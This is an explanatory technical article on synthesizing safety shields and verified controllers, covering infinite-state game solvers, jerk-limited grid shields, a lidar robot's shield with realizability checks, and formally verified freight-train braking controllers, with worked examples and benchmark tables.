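Most tools for infinite-state games accept specifications from undecidable classes and are designed to solve as many of them as possible. The obvious method is the backward computation used for finite games, with formulas in place of lists of states. It can run forever even when the answer is clear. For example, a car with no brakes that rolls towards a wall at one metre per step will hit it from any distance. The computation first marks a distance of 0 as lost, then every distance up to 1 m, then up to 2 m, and so on, without ever reaching the result that all distances are lost.

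*Acceleration* replaces these infinitely many rounds with one argument. A distance that falls by a metre at every step must eventually reach 0, so the solver can mark all distances as lost at once. The argument requires each decrease to be at least some fixed amount, because a real-valued distance can fall forever without reaching 0, for example by halving from 1 to ½ to ¼ and so on.

The solver also has to show that one player can force the decrease whatever the other does. *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2026) gives an example with two integers, x and y, in which the system has to bring y down to 0. The system can lower y when x is at most 0 or when the environment permits it, but the environment can then set x to any value. At other times, the system can lower x.

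Neither number is enough for the argument on its own, because the environment can withhold permission, so that y does not fall at every step, and can reset x to a huge value. But each reset of x comes with a decrease in y, and between resets x falls until the system can lower y again. Heim and Dimitrova report that existing tools fail on this example because there are too many possible arguments to search. Their method builds the argument from two simple ones, "y falls" and "x falls while y does not rise".

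They also let the solver reuse an argument. In an extended version of the game, the system must repeat the task forever while keeping a third number, c, at −200 or above. The earlier method has to prove the same thing separately for c ≥ −200, c ≥ −199, c ≥ −198 and so on until it reaches 0. The new method proves it once with a variable as the bound, then substitutes each number.

Splitting the game can also reduce the work. *Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2024) first solves a finite abstraction of the game, then uses the winning strategies from the abstraction to help identify smaller games for the accelerated solver.

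In *Issy* (2025), Heim and Dimitrova present a tool for combining temporal formulas with games over integers and real numbers. In one example, two components share a load, and neither load may be more than twice the other. The environment may add load for a while but eventually stops, and the system must then bring both loads to 0. The basic backward computation never finishes on this example, but Issy shows that the system can bring both loads to between 0.3 and 0.9 from any balanced state, and from there to 0 in a limited number of steps.

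Issy finds such arguments with *geometric acceleration*, which looks for a way to keep reducing the distance to the target. The older method gave an SMT solver constraints with placeholders for the solver to fill in with the unknown argument. Heim and Dimitrova compared the methods on a large set of benchmarks, allowing each run 20 minutes, one processor core and 4 GB of memory.

| Benchmarks | Number | Solved by older acceleration | Solved by geometric acceleration | Geometric, after simplifying the formulas |
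|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 95 | 62 | 89 | not applicable |
| Temporal formulas | 102 | 36 | 62 | 73 |
| Issy's own format | 56 | 40 | 40 | 42 |

These figures are counts of correct answers about whether a specification is realizable. With geometric acceleration, Issy found 130 specifications realizable and produced a C program for 106 of them. The other 24 answers would be of little use for a shield. Producing a program is difficult partly because the tool may still have to find Skolem functions, like the function f that gives a throttle for every curvature.

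*Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) summarises a different approach by Azzopardi and colleagues. Their tool, sweap, translates the problem into ordinary LTL and passes it to an existing synthesis tool. If the result depends on something the real system cannot do, sweap adds information to exclude it and tries again. This process may also run for ever, since each correction may exclude only one more step of an endless sequence. Azzopardi and colleagues therefore added a type of correction that deals with unbounded loops.

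According to Heim and Dimitrova, Issy mostly did better than the existing tools, including sweap. The comparison with sweap, on 147 benchmarks, was not quite on equal terms, because sweap had to construct a complete system while Issy only had to determine whether one exists, and the version of sweap they used lacked some of its memory-saving techniques.

Sweap works with integers but not real numbers, and the players must choose from a finite set, so it could not accept the throttle game in its original form, where the curvature and the throttle are real numbers. Issy does accept real-valued inputs and outputs. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* also mentions a 2025 method for LTL modulo theories, a version of LTL whose basic statements are conditions on numbers or other data. The method allows infinitely many inputs and outputs and can relate values in consecutive steps.

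### Acceleration and jerk on a grid

A grid makes the problem decidable again by leaving only finitely many values, but it requires many cells and loses precision, as described earlier. Limits on change still require memory, and Cano and colleagues calculate exactly how much. Their cars move on a road divided into numbered cells, and the shield uses recent positions to calculate speed, acceleration and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes.

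If s_t is the position at step t and each step lasts one unit of time, then:

- speed = s_t − s_{t−1}
- acceleration = s_t − 2s_{t−1} + s_{t−2}
- jerk = s_t − 3s_{t−1} + 3s_{t−2} − s_{t−3}

A car that visits cells 10, 13, 17 and 20 has speeds of 3, 4 and 3, accelerations of 1 and −1, and a jerk of −2. Speed, acceleration and jerk are the first, second and third differences of position, and the kth difference depends on k + 1 consecutive positions.

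Conversely, Cano and colleagues prove that, on a finite grid, a combination of limits up to order k can express any condition on k + 1 consecutive positions. The current position and speed determine the previous position, the acceleration then determines the one before, and so on. An engineer can therefore also write rules such as "the closer the car is to the obstacle, the harder it must brake".

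The simplest way to build a shield is to treat each sequence of k + 1 positions as one state of an ordinary safety game. Cano and colleagues show that k positions, including the current one, are enough, because the next position completes the sequence and the shield can check every next position that an action might lead to before allowing the action. For an acceleration limit, the shield stores the current and previous positions. For a limit on throttle changes, which has order 1, it stores only the current throttle, matching the earlier count of 101 states for a throttle rounded to steps of 0.01.

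They also prove that no general method can manage with fewer. For any k ≥ 2, they describe a game in which the environment first gives the controller a 0 or a 1, the car then passes through k − 1 identical cells, and the controller must then repeat the number. A controller that remembers k positions still has the number in memory, but one that remembers k − 1 has only the identical cells, so it gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one.

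The game is artificial, and some rules of order k need less memory. An ordinary acceleration limit, however, does depend on the car's previous position. If a shield stores only that the car is in cell 14, it cannot determine whether moving 3 cells would be braking hard or speeding up.

Adding the previous position also shows which states make a crash unavoidable. Suppose a wall stands in cell 20 and the car can reduce its speed by at most 1 per step. A car that has moved from cell 9 to cell 14 has a speed of 5. It can brake to 4 and reach cell 18, but the next move takes it at least 3 cells further, into the wall. If it came from cell 11, its speed is 3, and it can move 2 cells, then 1, and stop in cell 17. The car is in cell 14 in both cases, so its current position alone doesn't determine whether it can stop in time.

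### Solving one level at a time

The number of possible histories grows quickly. The largest grid in the experiments has about 65,000 positions, so there are about 1.8 × 10^19 sequences of four positions. Most of these would require the car to jump across the grid, so the algorithm can ignore them without changing the result.

If the specification limits several orders at once, the algorithm can also use the solution for one order to reduce the work for the next:

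1. Find the positions from which the car can always avoid the wall.
2. Among pairs of positions, consider only those that obey the speed limit and end in a position that survived step 1. Solve the game for these pairs.
3. Among sequences of three positions, consider only those that obey the acceleration limit and whose last two positions form a pair that survived step 2. Solve the game again.
4. Continue in the same way for jerk and higher orders.

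This never discards a safe history. If the car can satisfy all the limits up to jerk forever, it can also satisfy the limits up to acceleration forever, so its most recent positions must have been kept at the previous step. For the same reason, the algorithm only needs to consider actions that were safe at the previous level. Cano and colleagues prove that the resulting shield is exactly as permissive as one computed in a single pass.

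The experiments tested three methods on a two-dimensional grid. At each step the car chooses how many cells to move forwards and sideways, and the environment can alter the move slightly. The baseline method stores k + 1 positions, the direct method stores k, and the iterative method works level by level. The table shows seven of the ten test cases, with a time limit of 60 seconds on a laptop. The limits are on speed, acceleration, jerk and higher-order derivatives, in that order.

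| Grid | Limits | Baseline (s) | Direct (s) | Iterative (s) | States pruned before the last level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40 | 4, 5, 7 | 39.7 | 1.92 | 1.37 | 0% |
| 540 × 120 | 5, 2, 8, 10 | over 60 | over 60 | 24.3 | 89.7% |
| 540 × 120 | 6, 3, 9, 10 | over 60 | over 60 | over 60 | 0% |
| 20 × 20 | 4, 4, 6, 6, 20 | 52.8 | 8.1 | 2.54 | 90.0% |
| 20 × 20 | 3, 3, 6, 10, 20 | 46.5 | 5.44 | 6.52 | 58.7% |
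| 30 × 20 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 20 | 4.27 | 1.17 | 0.295 | 92.9% |
| 120 × 20 | 5, 2, 8, 10, 12 | 27.2 | 3.29 | 1.34 | 84.9% |

Storing one position fewer reduced memory use from 4,661 to 789 MB on the 20 × 20 grid with limits 4, 4, 6, 6 and 20, and working level by level reduced it further to 132 MB. The iterative method was the fastest in seven of the ten cases and slightly slower than the direct method in two. In the remaining case, every method ran out of time.

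Strict limits can make the computation easier. On the 540 × 120 grid, the iterative method discarded almost 90 per cent of the states before the last level and finished in 24 seconds in the case with stricter limits, but discarded none and did not finish in the case with looser limits. The two cases also differ in how far the car can move per step.

Cano and colleagues also simulated a car that tried to maintain its speed while heading towards a wall or an obstacle. With shields that limited higher-order derivatives, the car tended to avoid high speeds and sharp turns, and it took longer to finish. A shield that limited only speed let the car brake or swerve as suddenly as the grid allowed.

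They leave to future work how such a shield affects the continuous motion of a real car. One difficulty is that rounding can make a constant speed appear to change. A car moving steadily at 2.5 cells per step appears in cells 0, 2, 5, 7 and 10 if the shield rounds its position down. Its speed on the grid alternates between 2 and 3, its acceleration between 1 and −1, and its jerk between −2 and 2. With a jerk limit of 1, the shield would intervene even though the car's real jerk is 0.

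Shorter time steps make this worse. With one-metre cells, one converts a limit of order k to cells per step by multiplying it by the step length to the power k. A jerk limit of 2 m/s³ is therefore 2 cells with steps of one second, but 0.002 cells with steps of 0.1 seconds. Jerk on the grid is always a whole number, so the shield would then have to keep it at exactly 0. Cells one millimetre long would restore the limit of 2, but a 100 m stretch of road would then have 100,000 positions in one dimension alone.

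## A robot steering by lidar, checked before deployment

*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for a robot that crosses an unfamiliar room without a map, relying on its current sensor readings. The shield's collision rules use the measured distances directly, without dividing them into cells.

The robot carries a lidar whose 23 laser beams cover a full circle, each measuring the distance to the nearest obstacle in its direction. The robot also receives its position, its heading and the location of its destination. At each step, a neural network outputs a rotation and a forward or backward movement, both real numbers. After the network had trained for 500 episodes, the robot reached its destination in 98.1 per cent of trials but still hit an obstacle in 1.2 per cent.

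### From distances to limits on movement

The robot first turns by an angle a₁, where positive values mean a right turn, and then drives straight for a distance a₀. Kim and colleagues wrote separate rules for the turn and the drive.

The rule for right turns gives each beam i a threshold T_i, calculated in advance from the area that the robot's body sweeps in the largest possible right turn. If any beam's reading l_i is at or below its threshold, a₁ must not be positive, which means the robot may not turn right even slightly. A matching rule covers left turns, so a robot with obstacles close on both sides can only drive straight.

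The limit on driving forward varies with the distance, much as the throttle limit varies with curvature. For each beam at the front:

if l_i |cos θ_i′| ≤ W/2, then a₀ + H < l_i |sin θ_i′|.

Here W is the robot's width, H is the distance from the lidar to the robot's front edge, and θ_i′ is the direction of the beam's obstacle after the turn, measured clockwise from the robot's left. The condition tests whether the obstacle lies in the robot's path, and the conclusion keeps the robot from reaching it.

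Suppose the robot is 0.4 m wide, H is 0.1 m, and a beam at 80 degrees, slightly left of straight ahead, measures 1 m. The obstacle is 0.17 m to the side, which is within half the robot's width, so the robot may drive at most about 0.88 m. If the robot first turns right by 10 degrees, the obstacle is at 70 degrees and 0.34 m to the side, so this beam no longer limits the movement. Because the permitted distance depends on the chosen turn, the rule relates a sensor reading to two outputs at once.

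### An action for every reading

Kim and colleagues call a shield *proper* if it can find a permitted action for every observation and every history it may have stored. Before deployment, an algorithm checks that

for every observation o and every stored history h there is an action a that satisfies the rules.

This is the same kind of question as whether every curvature has a suitable throttle.

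The check uses the Boolean abstraction from the previous section, which translates numerical conditions into ordinary LTL. In the finite game, the environment chooses a class of inputs instead of a number. The class determines which combinations of conditions the system can make true, as the ranges of κ did for the throttle rule with a minimum throttle.

If an action breaks the rules while the robot is driving, a solver searches for real numbers that satisfy them. An optimiser can choose the solution that changes the rotation least, minimising |â₁ − a₁|, where a₁ is the original rotation and â₁ is the corrected one. This keeps the robot close to its intended direction, but it does not minimise the change in the distance driven.

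The robot can satisfy all the collision rules by neither turning nor driving, unless an obstacle is already touching it. But it might then stand still forever, so Kim and colleagues added rules against repetition, which require memory.

### Predicting the next region

They explain the difficulty with an agent on a line. Its position x is above 0 and at most 1, and at each step it moves by an amount a between −1 and 1, so its next position is x + a. To keep the agent from going below 0, they use the rule

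G (0 < x ≤ 1 → a ≥ −x).

The limit on a has to vary with x, as −x does. A fixed limit, such as "if x is below 1, a must not be below −1", would allow a = −0.9 at x = 0.5, which takes the agent to −0.4. The rule with −x still has a gap at x = 0, which the agent is allowed to reach. The condition 0 < x is false there, so the rule no longer restricts the next move. Replacing 0 < x with 0 ≤ x closes the gap.

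This rule needs no memory. A rule that does need memory might divide the line into four quarters and require the agent to stay out of each quarter for three steps after being there. The agent can satisfy this rule by visiting the quarters in turn. If it had to stay out for four steps, the rule would be unrealizable, because five consecutive positions would have to lie in five different quarters and there are only four.

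To express this as a specification, an engineer also has to state how the agent moves. The obvious formula is x = prev x + prev a, where prev gives the value from the previous step. It carries a real number from each step to the next, and the check may then never finish, for the reasons given in the previous section. Kim and colleagues instead predict the next region from the current values. For each region r, they write

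G (x + a ∈ r → X (x ∈ r)).

If x = 0.3 and a = 0.3, the sum is 0.6, so the agent will be in the third quarter at the next step. The condition x + a ∈ r refers only to current values. Only the quarter passes to the next step, and it takes two bits to store. Checking the rule requires storing only the last few quarters.

Kim and colleagues prove that a formula can be rewritten without prev if current values fully determine the next values it mentions. They call the formulas that can be rewritten this way the *anticipation fragment*. The approach assumes that the part of the robot's motion that matters for safety is known and deterministic, which would not hold if a wheel slipped. The example also relies on finitely many regions and a fixed number of steps.

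The rewritten formula can give a different result from the original because it does not record where in a region the agent is. Suppose the agent can move by at most 0.1 per step and must not spend more than four steps in a row in one quarter. A real agent can cross a quarter in three moves. In the game, however, the environment may put the agent back at the start of the quarter after each move, since the formula only specifies which quarter comes next. The algorithm would therefore report that no shield exists. The same imaginary motion made a constant gap between two cars appear to shrink on a grid.

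As with the hot-water tank's abstraction, the error can make the shield too strict but never unsafe.

No rewriting into a decidable form can avoid the loss in every case, because two positions that the system moves by 1 can serve as the counters of the two-counter machine from the previous section. That machine's instructions only need to distinguish zero from values above zero.

For the lidar robot, predicting one step ahead is enough to prevent collisions because the modeled robot has no momentum and stops at the end of each movement. Rules for a car would also have to account for its braking distance.

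### Running out of permitted actions

To stop the robot from going in circles, the shield keeps a queue of its most recent positions, headings and actions, and forbids an action if the robot recently took it at the same position and heading. Real numbers almost never repeat exactly, so Kim and colleagues use one grid for positions and headings and another for actions, and treat values in the same cell as equal. The collision rules still use continuous values rather than grid cells.

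The new rule conflicts with the option of standing still. Standing still keeps the robot in the same place, so it is not allowed to choose that action again until the entry leaves the queue. In a tight corner, the collision rules may forbid most movements and the new rule may forbid the rest.

Kim and colleagues tested nine combinations of queue length and action grid in 500 episodes each, without checking realizability beforehand. The table shows the number of episodes in which the shield found no permitted action.

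| Steps in the queue | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

Coarse grids do badly because a single stored action rules out every action in its cell, which can be a large share of the robot's possible actions when there are only three cells. Longer queues also rule out more actions.

With 100 steps and 30 cells, the robot had no failures in 500 test episodes, but the realizability check showed that the specification is unrealizable. The tests alone could only show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate was at most 0.6 per cent.

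The check can also be too strict. It lets the environment choose the stored history as well as the lidar readings, so it fails if any queue leaves no permitted action, even one that no sequence of movements could produce. The negative verdict for 100 steps and 30 cells may therefore reflect a rare danger that the tests missed or a history that can't occur. A positive verdict is not ambiguous in this way, because it covers every history, including impossible ones.

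For the remaining experiments, Kim and colleagues chose a realizable configuration. The published text describes it as a queue of 30 steps and 13 action cells, but their table has no such combination. The two numbers are probably swapped, since the table does include 13 steps with 30 cells. A swap would also make sense if the numbers refer to all the cells in the action grid, because 30 stored actions could rule out all 13 cells, whereas 13 stored actions would leave at least 17 of 30 cells for the collision rules to choose from.

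Testing can miss dangers in the neural network as well as in the rules. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 networks to steer an agent around obstacles in a simple two-dimensional world. The five best had no collisions in 100 random trials. But a verification program, which searches all possible inputs instead of sampling them, found that each of these five behaves unsafely on at least one input.

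In another measurement, the same networks also had collisions without a shield, at rates of 0.21 to 0.62 per cent. If these are percentages of trials, a network with a rate of 0.33 per cent would have about a 72 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

### Explaining why no shield exists

An engineer cannot tell from a verdict of "unrealizable" alone which rule to change. In principle, the environment's winning strategy contains the reason, but it can be a large automaton that is hard to read. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) instead look for a short sequence of inputs that makes a violation unavoidable.

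For the throttle rule with a minimum throttle of 0.3, one input is enough: κ = 0.04, the 25 m bend. Other conflicts take several steps. In one of their examples, the environment chooses an integer x, the system chooses an integer y, and there are two rules:

- If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1.
- If x is at least 2, y must be below x.

The environment plays 1 and then 2. The second y must be above 1 and below 2, which no integer is. This explanation doesn't apply to real numbers, because the system could then satisfy both rules by playing 1.5 at every step.

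To find such a sequence, the method writes out the rules for k steps and asks a solver whether

there are inputs x₀, …, x_{k−1} such that, for all outputs y₀, …, y_{k−1}, the rules are broken.

It starts with k = 1 and increases k until it finds an answer or reaches a set limit. One step is too few here because the system has not yet had to choose the y that must be above 1. With two steps, the solver finds 1 and 2.

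Rodríguez and colleagues call such a fixed sequence an *unconditional* explanation. Sometimes the environment can win only by responding to what the system does, which requires a *conditional* explanation. Another of their examples includes these rules, again for integers:

- If x is from 5 to 9, a negative y must be followed by a y above 9, and any other y by a y of at most 9.
- If x is from 10 to 15, y must be below x.
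- If x is above 15, y must be above x.

The environment starts with 7. If the system outputs a negative number, the environment plays 10, and the next y must be above 9 and below 10. If the system outputs zero or a positive number, the environment plays 18, and the next y must be at most 9 and above 18. No fixed pair of inputs achieves this in two steps.

Every unrealizable safety specification has a conditional explanation of some length, but it may not have an unconditional one, so failing to find a fixed sequence doesn't show that a shield exists. Conditional explanations are also much harder to compute, because "there is" and "for all" alternate at every step.

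Rodríguez and colleagues compared two ways of finding explanations on 16 specifications derived from eight industrial ones. One gives the numerical formulas directly to an SMT solver. The other applies the Boolean abstraction, then uses a solver for quantified Boolean formulas.

| Search | Numerical formulas | After Boolean abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, up to 100 steps | 11 to 19 s | 8 to 14 s, plus 3 to 7 s for the abstraction |
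| Conditional, up to 10 steps | 11 of 16 finished | all 16 finished, 13 of them in under 10 minutes |
| Conditional, up to 20 steps | 3 of 16 finished | 8 of 16 finished |

The abstraction saves almost no time on unconditional explanations once its own running time is included, but the search for conditional explanations often produces no answer without it.

The two kinds of explanation can suggest different repairs. In one example, a drone flies among obstacles, and wind makes the specification unrealizable. An unconditional explanation shows a wind so strong that the drone hits an obstacle whatever it does. A conditional one shows a wind that pushes the drone off course and, once the drone recovers, blows hard in the opposite direction. The engineer might respond to the unconditional explanation by assuming a limit on the wind's strength, and to the conditional one by assuming a limit on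 how fast the wind can change. The throttle example made a similar assumption about how quickly curvature changes.

For the lidar robot with 100 steps and 30 action cells, an explanation would be a set of lidar readings and a queue that together leave no permitted action. An engineer could then judge whether the robot's movements could ever fill the queue that way.

### Fewer collisions, but more timeouts

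Kim and colleagues tested the chosen shield with five versions of the neural network. Two were fully trained, and two came from an earlier stage of training. The fifth was one of the fully trained networks without its lidar data, though the shield could still use the lidar. The table shows the share of successful runs, with the share of collisions in brackets. Each figure is an average over 500 runs.

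| Network | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both, with optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.87 (0.03) | 0.87 (0.00) | 0.90 (0.00) | 0.92 (0.00) |
| Expert B | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.87 (0.00) | 0.90 (0.00) | 0.90 (0.00) |
| Moderate A | 0.77 (0.01) | 0.76 (0.00) | 0.79 (0.00) | 0.80 (0.00) |
| Moderate B | 0.85 (0.04) | 0.85 (0.00) | 0.87 (0.00) | 0.87 (0.00) |
| Unsafe (no lidar) | 0.22 (0.78) | 0.40 (0.00) | 0.47 (0.01) | 0.69 (0.01) |

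The blind network shows most clearly what each part of the shield contributes. Without a shield, every run ended in success or a collision. The collision rules removed the collisions, but 60 per cent of the runs then ended with the robot moving back and forth until time ran out. The loop rules reduced these timeouts to about 52 per cent, and the optimiser reduced them to about 30 per cent.

The optimiser raised success by 22 percentage points for the blind network and by at most two for the other four. Kim and colleagues describe the effect as small, which is true only for those four. The blind network may have gained more because the shield has to correct it far more often, so the choice among safe actions matters more.

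For the trained networks, the shield eliminated collisions with almost no loss in performance. The gains from the loop rules are less certain because they are only two or three percentage points, about as large as the variation between repeated experiments.

After Kim and colleagues added the loop rules, the blind network still collided in about 1 per cent of runs, although the specification was realizable. They attribute these collisions to obstacles that the lidar does not detect. If the 23 beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are almost 16 degrees apart, which leaves a gap of about 27 cm at 1 m. The corner of an obstacle can lie in that gap, and the rules only cover obstacles that a beam has hit. Kim and colleagues say more beams would prevent these collisions.

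No such accidents happened with the collision rules alone, perhaps because a robot that moves back and forth in one place rarely meets a new corner. The loop rules made the robot try other movements, which may have exposed an existing weakness.

In a second environment, the shield has complete information. Four agents must cross a map while keeping a minimum distance apart. Kim and colleagues tested four trained models. Without a shield, 53 to 66 per cent of runs succeeded, and the rest ended in a collision. With the shield, 93 to 97 per cent succeeded, and there were no collisions.

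The improvement is large partly because nobody had trained these agents to avoid each other, and a single collision ended the run. The experiment shows that a shield can add a safety rule that was missing from training, but not that it would help as much if the agents had already learned the rule.

### Calling the shield less often

Running a shield at every step can slow a controller considerably. Corsi and colleagues tested a shield on their five networks in the two-dimensional world. It eliminated all collisions and changed between 5.3 and 11 per cent of the actions, but made the system 31 to 40 times slower. Most of the extra time was spent on actions that were already safe.

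Their remedy is to find out in advance where the network can be trusted:

1. A program called ε-ProVe repeatedly divides the space of inputs into smaller regions. It tests sample points in each region and provisionally marks a region as safe if it finds no unsafe action there.
2. Marabou, a verification program for neural networks, tries to prove that the provisionally safe regions really are safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe.
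3. A clustering algorithm groups the unsafe regions, and the method describes them in a compact form that is quick to check.
4. While the system is running, the shield is active only when the current input lies in one of the unsafe regions.

Sampling alone would leave the same gap as the tests with 500 episodes, so the guarantee when the shield is off depends on the proof in step 2. If sampling wrongly marks a region as unsafe, the only effect is some unnecessary calls to the shield.

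Corsi and colleagues report that running the shield only in the unsafe regions significantly reduces the running time. The size of the reduction depends on how often the network enters those regions. Suppose a step with the shield takes 35 times as long as one without, and checking the region takes no time. If the shield is active in one step out of five, the average step takes about 8 times as long as one without the shield. This average can't fall much below 4 times, because the shield must be active for at least the roughly 8.5 per cent of actions that it changes.

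Much of the work happens before deployment, and it can be substantial. Verifying a single property of a neural network is NP-complete, and finding all the safe regions exactly is even harder, so ε-ProVe only approximates them. The regions are also verified for only one network. If further training changes that network, the engineer has to verify the regions again, whereas an ordinary shield would still work.

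## A train controller proved safe on curved and sloping track

An engineer can also handle the earlier pair of throttle rules without any cells, letters or backward computation. If the curvature changes by at most 0.01 per step, one formula describes a safe set of throttles:

u ≤ 0.5 − 10κ.

This formula allows exactly half of what the curvature rule allows, so it never breaks that rule. It also leaves a legal move at every step, because its limit never falls faster than the throttle can. A car that starts with zero throttle can therefore stay within the limit forever. At the six curvatures in the earlier table, the formula gives the same throttles as the backward computation. Between those curvatures it can be slightly too strict. At κ = 0.045, for example, it allows 0.05, although 0.1 would be safe.

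An *invariant* is a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. Checking this one took a few lines of algebra, but the method gives no way to find it. *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model* (Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) finds and proves invariants for a much harder case, a freight train that must stop before the *end of movement authority*, the point up to which it has permission to travel. The model from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, includes slope, curvature, air resistance and brakes that take time to build up force.

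### Programs with differential equations

The proofs use *differential dynamic logic* (dL), which Platzer developed for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. A short example by Platzer, in *ETCS Verification*, concerns a braking train with position p, speed v and end of authority e:

v² ≤ 2b(e − p) → [a := \*; ?(a ≤ −b); {p′ = v, v′ = a}] p ≤ e.

The square brackets contain a program. It sets the acceleration a to any real number, keeps only the runs in which the train brakes at least as hard as b, and then lets the train move according to the differential equations for any length of time. The brackets mean that p ≤ e is true after every run. A run may end at any moment, so the formula requires p ≤ e throughout the braking manoeuvre.

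Two more symbols are enough for a controller. The program α ∪ β runs either α or β, and α\* repeats α any number of times. A simple train controller that makes a decision at least every T seconds is then

(a := −B) ∪ (?(e − p > D); a := A).

The train may always brake at rate B, but it may accelerate at rate A only if more than a distance D remains. The safety claim has the form

start condition → [(controller; motion)\*] e − p > 0.

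The safety proof needs an invariant that follows from the start condition, remains true after one round of control and motion, and implies e − p > 0. The same argument applies to every later round, so the proof covers journeys of any length. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks each step.

### The stopping distance as a runtime check

On level track, a train that brakes at rate B needs v²/2B metres to stop. The invariant is that more than this distance remains. While the train brakes, the braking distance shrinks at a rate of v metres per second, and so does the remaining distance, so the inequality stays true. Before allowing acceleration, the controller has to make sure that the invariant will still hold after T seconds:

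D = vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B.

The first two terms are the distance covered while accelerating, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed.

On a downhill slope, gravity adds acceleration m, so A becomes A + m and B becomes B − m. A slope of 1 per cent adds about 0.1 m/s². The table gives the distances for a train at 20 m/s, taking A as 0.2 m/s² and B as 0.5 m/s² for illustration.

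| | Level track | 1 per cent downhill |
|---|---|---|
| Braking at once | 400 m | 500 m |
| Accelerating for 1 s, then braking | 428 m | 535 m |
| Accelerating for 10 s, then braking | 694 m | 876 m |

Suppose the train has 430 m left on level track and the controller decides once a second whether to accelerate. The check allows it to, because accelerating for one second and then braking to a stop would take 428 m. A second later the train is moving at 20.2 m/s with about 410 m left. Accelerating for another second before braking would take 436 m, so the controller must brake now, and the train stops about 2 m before the limit.

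The tool ModelPlex derives such checks from the verified program. Each check is a formula over the current and proposed values, which a computer can evaluate without solving a differential equation. If the formula is false, the brakes override the driver or the software. ModelPlex can also use minimum and maximum to compute a margin, as signal temporal logic does. For the train, this margin mixes metres with metres per second squared, so Kabra and colleagues interpret only its sign.

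### Slope and curvature as functions of position

The full model adds several effects to the commanded acceleration a:

v′ = a + brakes + slope(p) + curve(p) + drag(v).

Curvature is part of the physics here, whereas in the throttle rule it limited what the driver was allowed to do. A bend increases friction between wheels and rails, so curve(p) is never positive and the stopping distance is shorter. The theorem guarantees only that the train stops before the end of its authority, so the train could still take a bend too fast.

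The proof treats the track's slope and curve as unknown functions and assumes limits on them that hold at every position, such as a steepest permitted slope. The train's computer later supplies the map of its own line. One proof therefore covers infinitely many tracks, whereas a grid would need a new computation for each.

The simplest controller assumes the steepest downhill slope everywhere, even when the train is climbing. To do better, Kabra and colleagues also limit how quickly slope and curve resistance can change along the track. Curve resistance changes gradually for a long train because it depends on the average curvature beneath the train. A 1,500 m train leaving a bend at 20 m/s takes 75 seconds to straighten out completely.

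These limits lead to a circular problem. The slope ten seconds from now depends on how far the train travels, which depends on its speed, which depends on the slope. The solution is to start with a crude estimate and use it to get a better one:

1. Assume the steepest slope, 1 per cent in this example. The train in the table then reaches at most 23 m/s in ten seconds and travels less than 230 m.
2. If the train is now on level track and the gradient changes by at most 0.1 percentage points per 100 m, the slope can reach only 0.23 per cent in that distance.
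3. Recalculate the speed and distance with this gentler slope.

The required distance falls from 876 to 829 m. The braking part of the formula still assumes the steepest slope, which keeps the distance from falling further. More rounds would tighten the estimate again, but each one makes the proof longer and improves the estimate by less than the one before.

The controller must also account for air brakes, whose force grows as the change in air pressure travels along the train and then levels off. Assuming full force at once is unsafe, and ignoring the air brakes makes the train stop too early. Kabra and colleagues calculate the distance covered during the build-up with a formula that includes the cube of the time, and they prove separate cases for brakes still building up and brakes at full force.

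The formula cannot represent drag exactly, because drag grows with the square of the speed and the exact solution of the equation contains a tangent. Like sines and cosines, tangents make the problem undecidable in general. The controller therefore uses a polynomial that treats drag as constant at its current value. This is safe only if the train has enough power to keep accelerating, because drag decreases if the train slows down. When the train lacks that power, the controller uses a formula that leaves drag out. This method needs no cells, but it can also lose some precision.

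### Later braking in simulation

Kabra and colleagues compared their controller with an existing braking algorithm for freight trains, which predicts the stopping distance by numerical simulation and adds a safety margin. The simulated train weighed about 11,000 tons and approached at 60 mph (97 km/h) through a trough, where the track goes from 0.5 per cent downhill to 0.5 per cent uphill. The existing algorithm's prediction was too short for 19 of 400 possible end points. The table shows one of these 19 cases and a similar test on a crest with 3 per cent slopes.

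| Controller | Trough | Crest |
|---|---|---|
| Existing algorithm with margin | 616 m short of the limit | 469 m short |
| Existing algorithm without margin | 3 m past the limit | 4 m past |
| Verified controller | 101 m short | 161 m short |

The FRA's performance target is to stop no more than 305 m short, so in both cases the margin made the existing algorithm safe but too cautious. The end points were chosen for their difficulty, and the results do not show how the two controllers would compare on an average journey.

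The theorem also does not cover the crest result, because its proof assumes that the locomotives can hold the train on the steepest slope without air brakes, and the locomotives in that test could not. In another test that broke this assumption, a stationary train on a 3 per cent slope began to roll and passed its limit before the air brakes had built up enough force. No controller could have prevented this by braking earlier, because the train was already stationary.

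In *Train Verification and Control Envelope Synthesis*, a talk about the project, Kabra (2023) says the proof script for this guarantee is 2,545 lines long and describes this part of the work as "Human Effort Intensive". Railroads can reuse the result, however. According to *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023), substituting the values for a particular train and railroad gives a verified system for them, and another tool can turn the verified model into code. That conversion matters because the proof uses exact real numbers, whereas the train's computer rounds them.

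### Computing the permitted actions

*CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for the conditions. It produces a *control envelope*, a program that permits every action CESAR can show to be safe and does not choose among them. The engineer specifies the possible actions, the equations of motion and the safety condition, but leaves blanks for the invariant and the condition on each action. CESAR fills in the blanks by treating the problem as a game between the controller and the environment, as shield synthesis does, but with formulas instead of lists of states.

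For a train on level track, it works as follows:

1. Find the states from which a single action, repeated forever, is safe. Here the action is braking, and the result is e − p > v²/2B.
2. For each action, find the states from which one control period of that action leads back into this set. For acceleration, the result is e − p > D, with the formula for D given above.

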